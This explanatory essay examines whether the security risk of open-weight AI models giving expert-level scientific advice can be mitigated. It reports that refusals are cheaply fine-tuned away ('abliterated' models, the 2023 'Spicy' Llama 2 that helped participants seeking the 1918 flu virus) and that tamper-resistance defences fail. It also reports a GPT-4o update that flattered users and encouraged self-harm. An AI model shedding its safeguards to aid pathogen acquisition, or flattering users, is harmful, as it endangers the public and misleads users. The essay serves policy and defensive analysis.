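# Open-weight AI models and expert-level scientific advice: can the security risk be mitigated?

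## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone may download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Companies publish weights for commercial and scientific reasons, and many researchers and small firms depend on them. The security debate is about models whose scientific and engineering advice equals that of the best human specialists. According to one argument, once such a model is public, no safeguard will keep it from helping people build weapons of mass harm, so publishing it creates a permanent security risk. A safeguard here means any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from helping with serious harm. Judging this argument requires knowing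 what control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them in a set order. The program turns text into numbers and combines these with the weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

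A model's weights start as random values, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the model on a passage from the training data, compares the prediction with the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and a working competence in fields such as programming and chemistry. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate multiplies the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. For example, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

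Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a small set of data to change its behaviour. A model fresh from its main training will continue any text, so developers fine-tune it on example conversations to turn it into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some. Anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals, which works just as well and costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

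### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", a software term that implies access to more than the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes three components of an advanced model: the training data, the code and the weights. Traditional open source includes everything someone would need to inspect and rebuild the work. Most "open" AI releases include the weights but leave out the data or part of the code, so a user can run and change the model but not rebuild it from scratch. The software foundation Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The term is still used loosely. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can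 lack oversight*, describes the Chinese model family Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, using the less demanding test of whether the source code is public.

The missing data makes little difference to security, since nobody needs it to run or fine-tune a model. Licences make little difference either. The licence of one recent Kimi model permits use, modification and redistribution. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes two commercial conditions. Large hosting businesses must sign a separate agreement, and very successful products must display the model's name. Some licences do forbid harmful uses, but such terms are unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing, and a developer has few ways to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although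 Meta's terms prohibited this.

### Who publishes, and how large the models are

Kimi K3 is a good example of a large open release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. Only some are active because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. Most of the model consists of 896 blocks, and a small routing component selects 16 of them for each token.

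Each weight takes up about four bits, so the whole model is roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on one external hard drive. The model is harder to run than to store. A copy of the model card on Dell's portal lists only one compatible Dell machine, a data-centre server with NVIDIA's B300 chips. A person without such a machine can rent one, or use the model through a company that hosts it.

Hosting by others is also part of the reason to publish the weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are published, other companies can run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve.

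Kimi K3 set a record for size that newer open releases have matched but not beaten. Before it, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. In early November Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3's, because the new model is Kimi K3 with further training. On a test of command-line coding, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for the new model, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are the developer's own figures, and because they measure programming, they are little evidence of how well the model would advise someone working in a laboratory.

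In August, Alibaba promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). In December, the Shanghai company MiniMax unveiled M4, which has 2.74 trillion, and Global Times reported that it planned to release the weights (*MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*). Chinese firms dominate at this scale, and their models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, over the year to July 2026 (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). The French company Mistral also published a model of about one trillion parameters in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer open-weight models. Mozilla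 estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

### The controls that survive publication

A developer that keeps its weights private can apply several layers of control to the model. Most of them depend on every question passing through the developer's own machines.

| Control | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | They come with the weights, but users can fine-tune them away |
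| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs scan the traffic and block some of it | Anyone running a private copy can leave them out |
| Identity checks | The developer can ask who a customer is before granting access | The developer can check the first downloader, who can pass the file on |
| Logs | The developer can record requests and search them for misuse | A private copy sends no record to the developer |
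| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | A private copy needs no account |
| Patches | One update changes the model for every user | Each holder decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops serving the model | The developer can take down its own page, and existing copies go on working |

Trained refusals are the only item in the table that comes with the downloaded file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best hope to make removing them onerous. They consider external filters trivial to disable. Most people don't even need to do the fine-tuning, because altered models are easy to find. A CBS News search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, slang for models whose refusals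 somebody has removed, returned more than 8,000.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, slightly overstated the case when he told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". A model the size of Kimi K3 is expensive to run, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. But each host decides how much of this to do, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can go to a laxer one or rent the hardware. People who want to misuse the model have the strongest reason to take that trouble.

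Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users of both open and closed models find prompts that get past refusals, and some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which researchers have used to bring out harmful behaviour without access to the weights. The closed developer's advantage is that it can do more after a failure. Anthropic learned that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It says it banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. Every step depended on seeing how people used the models, which a developer can't do when copies run on other people's machines.

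### A dangerous ability found a month after release

Suppose two developers release equally capable models on 1 March, one closed and one with open weights. Both developers tested for dangerous abilities beforehand and found nothing alarming. On 1 April an outside biologist shows that, when questions are phrased a certain way, either model can diagnose failed experiments with a dangerous pathogen about as well as a specialist.

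The closed developer can block the topic with a filter the same day, or take the model offline and restore the previous version. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The developer can then search its logs for users who asked such questions in March, ban their accounts and report the worst cases to the authorities. Over the following weeks it can retrain the model, retest it and put it back into service. None of this takes back an answer that a user received on 15 March. The logs may also be incomplete, and if a thief has copied the weights, the closed developer is in much the same position as the open one.

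The developer of the open model can also delete the files from its own page and ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take down copies. It can publish corrected weights, repair the version on its own servers and urge hosting companies to do the same. These steps reduce casual access. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it, but they add that nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Their example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same company that could roll back GPT-4o. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Some of those downloads must be repeats, but even a small fraction of them would be far more copies than anyone could trace.

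A copy of the weights is complete, runs without an internet connection, and needs nothing further from the developer. An expiry date or a remote off-switch would have to be built into the program that runs the weights, which a user can replace. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". By April, other people will also have made fine-tuned and compressed versions under new names and in several countries. Some may have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities cheaply. A model made that way can keep a dangerous ability even if every copy of the original disappears. Corrected weights help those who want a safer model, but anyone the correction is meant to stop will keep the old one.

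The closed developer can repair its model before warning the public. If the open developer announces what the biologist found, it alerts laboratories and governments, but it also tells everyone with a copy what the model can do.

With open weights, the discovery might have come sooner, perhaps in the first week instead of the fifth, because outside researchers can examine a published model more closely than one behind a company's interface. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Earlier discovery is an advantage, but the developer would still have no way to act on copies already downloaded.

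A developer that intends to publish weights can be sure only of the precautions it takes beforehand. Moonshot seems to have reached this conclusion about computer security. It removed hacking-related material from the training data before releasing K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. Even with the cuts, the model did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July.

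### Uplift and marginal risk

How much this matters depends on the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person could use. Marginal risk is the risk that a particular release adds beyond the risk already posed by existing models, books and the internet.

Suppose that 2 in 100 people with a certain training would complete some harmful task using books and a search engine, and that 6 in 100 would do so with a new model. The uplift over books and search is four percentage points. But if 5 in 100 would succeed with a model that is already free to download, publishing the new one adds only one point. (The full risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.) Defenders of open release can fairly insist on the smaller figure, because withholding the new model would not take the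 old one away. But the baseline rises with every release. Developers could compare each new model with the last open one and find a marginal risk of one point each time, yet after ten releases the success rate would have risen from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100.

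## The argument, premise by premise

Even if every model published so far adds little risk, a later one might add a great deal, and the argument against publication is about that later model. It concerns models that give expert-level advice, including help when an experiment fails. It has five premises:

1. Some future model's advice will let small groups cause mass harm.
2. Whatever a published model is able to say, someone can make it say.
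3. Nobody can take a published model back.
4. Defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, will not arrive in time.
5. Keeping the weights closed would avoid much of the harm.

Few people dispute premise 3, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, open with the International AI Safety Report's statement of it.

The words "able to say" complicate premise 2. A model that has learned dangerous material and then been trained to refuse to explain it can still explain it, and fine-tuning will make it do so. But a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, and someone would then have to teach the model what it had missed. Ruling out every safeguard therefore requires a stronger premise, that people who want the dangerous ability can afford either to uncover it or to add it.

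Besides making a forecast about AI, premise 1 assumes that some people want to cause mass harm and mainly lack good advice. Premise 5 could be false even if the other four are true, for instance if someone steals the closed weights or a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model.

### What follows if only some premises hold

| Premises granted | What follows |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | A developer permanently loses control of every model it publishes, which matters only as much as the model is dangerous |
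| 1 | Some models will be dangerous, closed ones included. Nothing follows yet about publishing |
| 1 and 2 | A published model will help anyone who wants its help, but the developer could watch for trouble and withdraw it |
| 1 and 3 | A mistake would be permanent, but a developer could publish safely once it had a safeguard that held |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No safeguard inside the model will contain the danger. Other defences might |
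| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Publication leads to harm that nobody is ready to stop. Withholding the model may still achieve little if the same help is available elsewhere |
| All five | Withholding the weights would prevent much of the harm. Whether a developer should do so also depends on what publication is worth |

The conclusion depends on premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are already close to true of Kimi K3 and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, so without premise 1 the argument would count against most existing open models. The other premises can also be weakened somewhat without defeating the argument. For example, if outside defences stopped half of all attempts, the other half could still be disastrous. But if a model can at most save a trained virologist a few afternoons of library research, the argument has little force. Getting from "this is dangerous" to "don't publish" also requires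 premise 5.

Someone can also accept nearly all of this and still not oppose publication. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. He estimated that publishing models with that ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a very large pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thought such releases would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. (An increase of 0.1 points gives about 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about a third of a point, or pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.) He assumed premise 5, that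 good safeguards on closed models would prevent most of these deaths.

Greenblatt nevertheless judged that the benefits were probably larger. Open weights help researchers outside the AI companies study how to keep AI systems under human control, and he put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He would not campaign for such releases, but he thought people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against them. Without that benefit he would consider the releases harmful, since he estimated the expected damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could therefore use his damage estimate to argue against publication.

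Other writers reject premise 4. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander grants that no developer can permanently stop people from misusing a published model. But he expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he expects the first small attack to frighten governments into banning new releases. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack in between. Premise 3 raises a further difficulty, because a ban would leave existing models in circulation. The small attack would therefore have to happen before anyone published a model capable of enabling the worst attacks.

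Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects closed models to be so far ahead that governments could use them to find and stop any group building a weapon with an open one. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) reproduces his view and objects that it requires something close to worldwide surveillance within about two years. The essay adds that models are already beginning to help with biological weapons, before any such system exists. These are good reasons not to rely on Kokotajlo's defence, but they don't show that more ordinary measures, such as DNA screening, will also come too late.

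### The 2023 hackathon

The best-known version of the argument is in an October 2023 preprint by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* The preprint describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its senior author was the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt.

The study was about future models with reliable safeguards, but none existed, so it used a 2023 model as a stand-in. It assumed that a future model would refuse any dangerous request, however innocently phrased. The models of 2023 were easier to fool but did refuse openly malicious requests. If people made only openly malicious requests, a 2023 model would respond much as the future one would.

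The researchers recruited 17 people for a hackathon through professional networks around Boston. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology. Each had between one and three hours to play a bioterrorist who was open about wanting the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The 1918 virus killed 50 to 100 million people, but the researchers chose it partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not spread if released.

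Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 and could also search the web. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta, and the study used the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest available at the time. The "Base" version was the chat model as Meta published it. For the "Spicy" version, the researchers took a copy that other developers had already fine-tuned to stop refusing and trained it further on virology papers. They put the cost of removing the refusals at $200 and of the virology training at about $20, whereas training the original model had cost an estimated $5 million.

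Base almost always refused. Spicy nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Whenever participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked Spicy for it and got it. They also reported that Spicy could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its false answers. That would be hard for a beginner, and the participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and references.

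Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable later models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents and other biological weapons. They proposed making developers who publish weights liable for any resulting catastrophes.

### The missing comparison group

Every participant had web search, and no group worked with web search alone, so nobody can tell how much of what the participants learned came from the models.

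A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn (2023), made this the centre of *Propaganda or Science*, a long critique of the research on open models and bioterrorism. 1a3orn asked for evidence on whether a model provides information that people cannot easily find elsewhere, and on whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in obtaining materials, growing them and testing them, even a perfect adviser can remove only the remaining 0.1%. 1a3orn compared this with nuclear weapons, where governments can guard refined uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. The hackathon provided no evidence on either point, because its checklist of key information came from public sources and participants did not have to do any laboratory work.

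Gopal and colleagues addressed part of this in the preprint. They argued that a language model makes it much easier to understand a complicated subject and to judge whether a plan is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. They did not claim that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. 1a3orn responded by rewriting their paragraph with Google search in place of language models, and remarked that most people would not ban search engines for that reason.

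The parody shows that ease alone is not enough to support the argument, since libraries and search engines also make things easier. But it doesn't show that a model adds as little as a search engine does. A good model can read a description of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a search engine cannot do. A comparison group would have measured how much difference this makes.

In online replies to critics, one author agreed that including a group with only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered this but decided against it. The same author accepted that the experiment did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. This author and another maintained that the central claim was about future models, and the second admitted that they had not made the distinction clear enough.

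Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the authors at SecureBio, made a more sympathetic version of the same complaint. Writing in a personal capacity in *Public Weights?* (2023), he thought it was unclear which of two claims the paper was meant to support. The first was that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards easily, which he thought the experiment demonstrated well. The second was that a model without safeguards was already helping people towards a pandemic, and to test this he wanted a control group with no language model. Even that would leave some doubt, he noted, because a real attacker could also take a biology class or pay an expert to answer questions. He guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market on the question gave this a probability of 17%.

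### From Llama 2 to future models

A test of a 2023 model can support a claim about how later models will lose their refusals, because greater scientific ability does not protect refusals from fine-tuning. People have kept removing refusals from each new generation of open models.

"No matter how robustly safeguarded" covers much more than refusals. Base stood in for a model that declines every dangerous request, but it could not represent one that resists fine-tuning or one that never learned virology, so the hackathon tested neither protection.

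1a3orn noticed that one detail of the study might even favour data filtering. The second version of the preprint, from 1 November 2023, reported that the extra virology training had not appreciably improved Spicy. If fine-tuning on scientific papers adds so little, perhaps a developer could safely publish a model that had never been trained on the subject. This is weak evidence, though, because the preprint gave no comparison to support its statement, as 1a3orn pointed out. Llama 2 may also have learned much of the same material in its original training, leaving little for the extra training to add.

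The experiment gives almost no support to premise 1. Projecting a trend requires at least one measurement, and the hackathon didn't measure Spicy's uplift over web search, so that uplift could have been zero. Gopal and colleagues relied instead on the general pace of improvement in AI. They were right that models would get much better, but a model can get better at answering biology questions without making an attack more likely to succeed. The case for premise 1 has to rest on later trials that had comparison groups.

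1a3orn concluded that if the claim is a forecast, the experiment is irrelevant to it. One author replied that policymakers would have found the argument less clear without a demonstration. That seems a fair defence of the hackathon as an illustration, and it illustrated premise 2 well, but the reply doesn't address doubts about premise 1.

### Four meanings of "unmitigable"

People who say that nobody can mitigate the risk may mean that a solution is impossible in principle, that no known method works, that the known methods cost too much, or that only defences outside the model can help. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

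The claim of impossibility is trivially true if the attacker has unlimited resources, since they could train a dangerous model without downloading anything. But the security argument is about small groups, so it depends on proving that no safeguard could ever make tampering (altering the weights to remove safeguards or restore dangerous abilities) too expensive for them, and nobody has proved this.

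The proven results are narrower. Some defences try to arrange a model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning takes far more steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of these defences with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. It recommends looking for defences that work differently. A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), shows that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will resist tampering. A defence may still work without a guarantee, and neither result excludes every possible defence.

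The evidence so far appears to show that no known method works against a determined attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that nobody has a method that definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. This finding covers only known methods, and a better one could overturn it. Casper and colleagues set out a research programme of 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

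Whether a filter removes too much useful knowledge is partly a matter of judgement. A developer could leave all of biology out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to give more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. It also makes the model less useful to biologists. Researchers can measure both effects, but experiments can't settle whether the protection is worth the lost usefulness, and a drug company may well judge that differently from a biosecurity official.

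If only outside defences can help, the risk can still be mitigated, and the dispute is then about premise 4. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders, with serious identity checks on customers, could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs. He doesn't expect it to do so once models can substantially help with research into new biological weapons. Evidence about how well screening works and how quickly governments and suppliers adopt it could support or refute his view.

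The lack of a known method is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether to publish an expert-level model this year, because a safeguard invented next year would come too late for that model. But ruling out such releases permanently would require proof, or something close to it, that no method is possible.

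## Whether expert-level advice puts mass harm within reach

Premise 1 is that some future model's advice will let small groups cause mass harm. How likely this is depends on what "expert-level advice" means. People use the phrase both for explaining what is in the textbooks and for designing something that no specialist has ever made. The table divides such advice into four grades, with a harmless example of each from the commercial production of insulin in bacteria.

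| Grade of advice | Harmless example | Nearest Anthropic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explaining published knowledge | Describing how bacteria produce insulin | None |
| 2. Helping a novice when work goes wrong | Working out from a beginner's notes and photographs why the bacteria keep dying | CB-1 |
| 3. Saving a trained team time | Doing three weeks of a research team's reading and data analysis in two days | None, under the current wording |
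| 4. Designing something no expert has made | Inventing a form of insulin that works better than any existing one | CB-2 |

Anthropic uses the two thresholds in the last column to decide how heavily to guard its Claude models. *CB Threat Models*, part of a set of outside notes on the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. Unlike CB-1, which covers weapons that already exist, CB-2 covers new ones.

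The thresholds match the four grades only roughly, because they depend on how much harm a model could help someone do, while the grades describe the kind of help it gives. A model that only explained textbooks would still cross CB-1 if a good explanation were all a science graduate needed.

By May 2026 Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the newer version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it leaves a gap at grade 3, since a model can now give a capable team a great deal of help and still fall short of CB-2.

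### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time, but had not crossed CB-2. Outside notes on a page titled *Claude Mythos Preview* list the reasons it fell short of CB-2: the model lacked original scientific reasoning, made overly elaborate plans and was poor at judging what was feasible.

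In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but put it below CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that can give such help and still falls below CB-2 is an example of the gap at grade 3. Anthropic also put Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2 in July, and its judgment on CB-2 stayed the same for Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

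Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution, and it doesn't mean that anyone has seen a science graduate develop such weapons with the model's help. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to do so.

These are also a developer's assessments of its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for depending on labour-intensive tests, and notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it.

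### Models against virologists

Much of the evidence on grade 2 comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and that 172 of the questions require interpreting an image.

Each question comes with a list of statements, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a list of five would succeed once in 32 tries on average. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. They scored about 22% overall and 21.1% on the questions without images. The strongest reasoning model of early 2025 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. Mythos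 Preview scored 57.4%, according to Section 2 of the outside notes on Anthropic's April card.

The test shows that models can answer many questions about practical virology, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers. An expert has already chosen the relevant details for each question and stated them in technical language. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

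In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could get this knowledge from the models. The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

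On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models, slightly above the experts, and 5.1% without them. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts stayed ahead on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. The scores on the multiple-choice and short-answer tests came from only ten people, who switched between working with and without models and always knew which they were doing.

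On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models, so the novices were not using some of the good advice they received. They may use more of it as they get used to the tools. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave everybody the key scientific paper, and the models made no measurable difference. Participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing over the paper removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If so, part of what looks like grade 2 help was grade 1 help. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

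### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study that made the comparison the 2023 hackathon lacked. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

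For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the models clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

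But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest decrease in success as well as a large increase, although the probability of some increase was about 85% under the model.

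For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 1.32 would give a rate of about 9%, an uplift of two percentage points. The upper limit would give a rate between 15% and 16%, an uplift of nine points.

Some of the detailed results favour the models more than the main result does. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of those without, and the gap was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21. People who get further before failing might succeed with more time, but the trial can't show whether they would.

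Participants did poorly at assembling DNA with or without the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the group with access to the models came to believe they were less useful over the eight weeks.

The models of mid-2025 are now well behind the best ones, and a better model should give wrong DNA sequences less often. Participants also had only four hours of training in using the models. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift. But participants received an equipped laboratory and the DNA fragments, some of their work was simplified, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Even the success rate of 5% or 6% is therefore much higher than they would have reached on their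 own.

### Written plans and expert teams

No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models. In trials with newer models, participants wrote plans, which other people then graded.

Anthropic ran an early version of this kind of trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. The group with Claude is usually quoted as scoring 2.53 times as high. That figure is unconfirmed, and it compares marks for plans written by very small groups, so it doesn't show that 2.53 times as many people would have produced a weapon.

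The trial still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. According to the company's *System card* (2025), the trial was part of the evidence on which Anthropic decided that it could not rule out serious help to novices.

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked participants to write virology protocols and counted the critical failures in them. People using the model averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A wiki page titled *Claude Mythos Preview* gives 11.6 for people with only the internet, but a wiki is a weak source for the most important number here. If that figure is accurate, the model eliminated more than half of the critical failures, but any of the about four that remained might be enough to make a real attempt fail.

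Specialists who tested the same model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, a level Anthropic describes as a "force multiplier", and none gave it the top rating.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 contains the best evidence on grades 3 and 4. Expert teams used the model to work on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. The participants' and graders' judgments are both guesses about work that nobody did, but they suggest the model saved a lot of time.

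However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic writes that the model cited papers barely relevant to the problem and mistook small changes to existing work for new ideas. So grade 3 help seems to be available already, but grade 4 help is not, at least from general-purpose chat models.

Specialised software could bring grade 4 closer. Biological design tools are AI programs that predict or propose the structure of proteins and other molecules, and are hard for non-specialists to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models that can operate other software by themselves. The researchers found that the models could take the first steps with such tools, and recommended testing next whether the models can design anything with them.

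### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily put into words, such as recognising by eye that a dish of cells is unhealthy. Researchers have long counted it among the main obstacles to making biological weapons. If they are right, a model that gives advice in words should be of limited use to a beginner.

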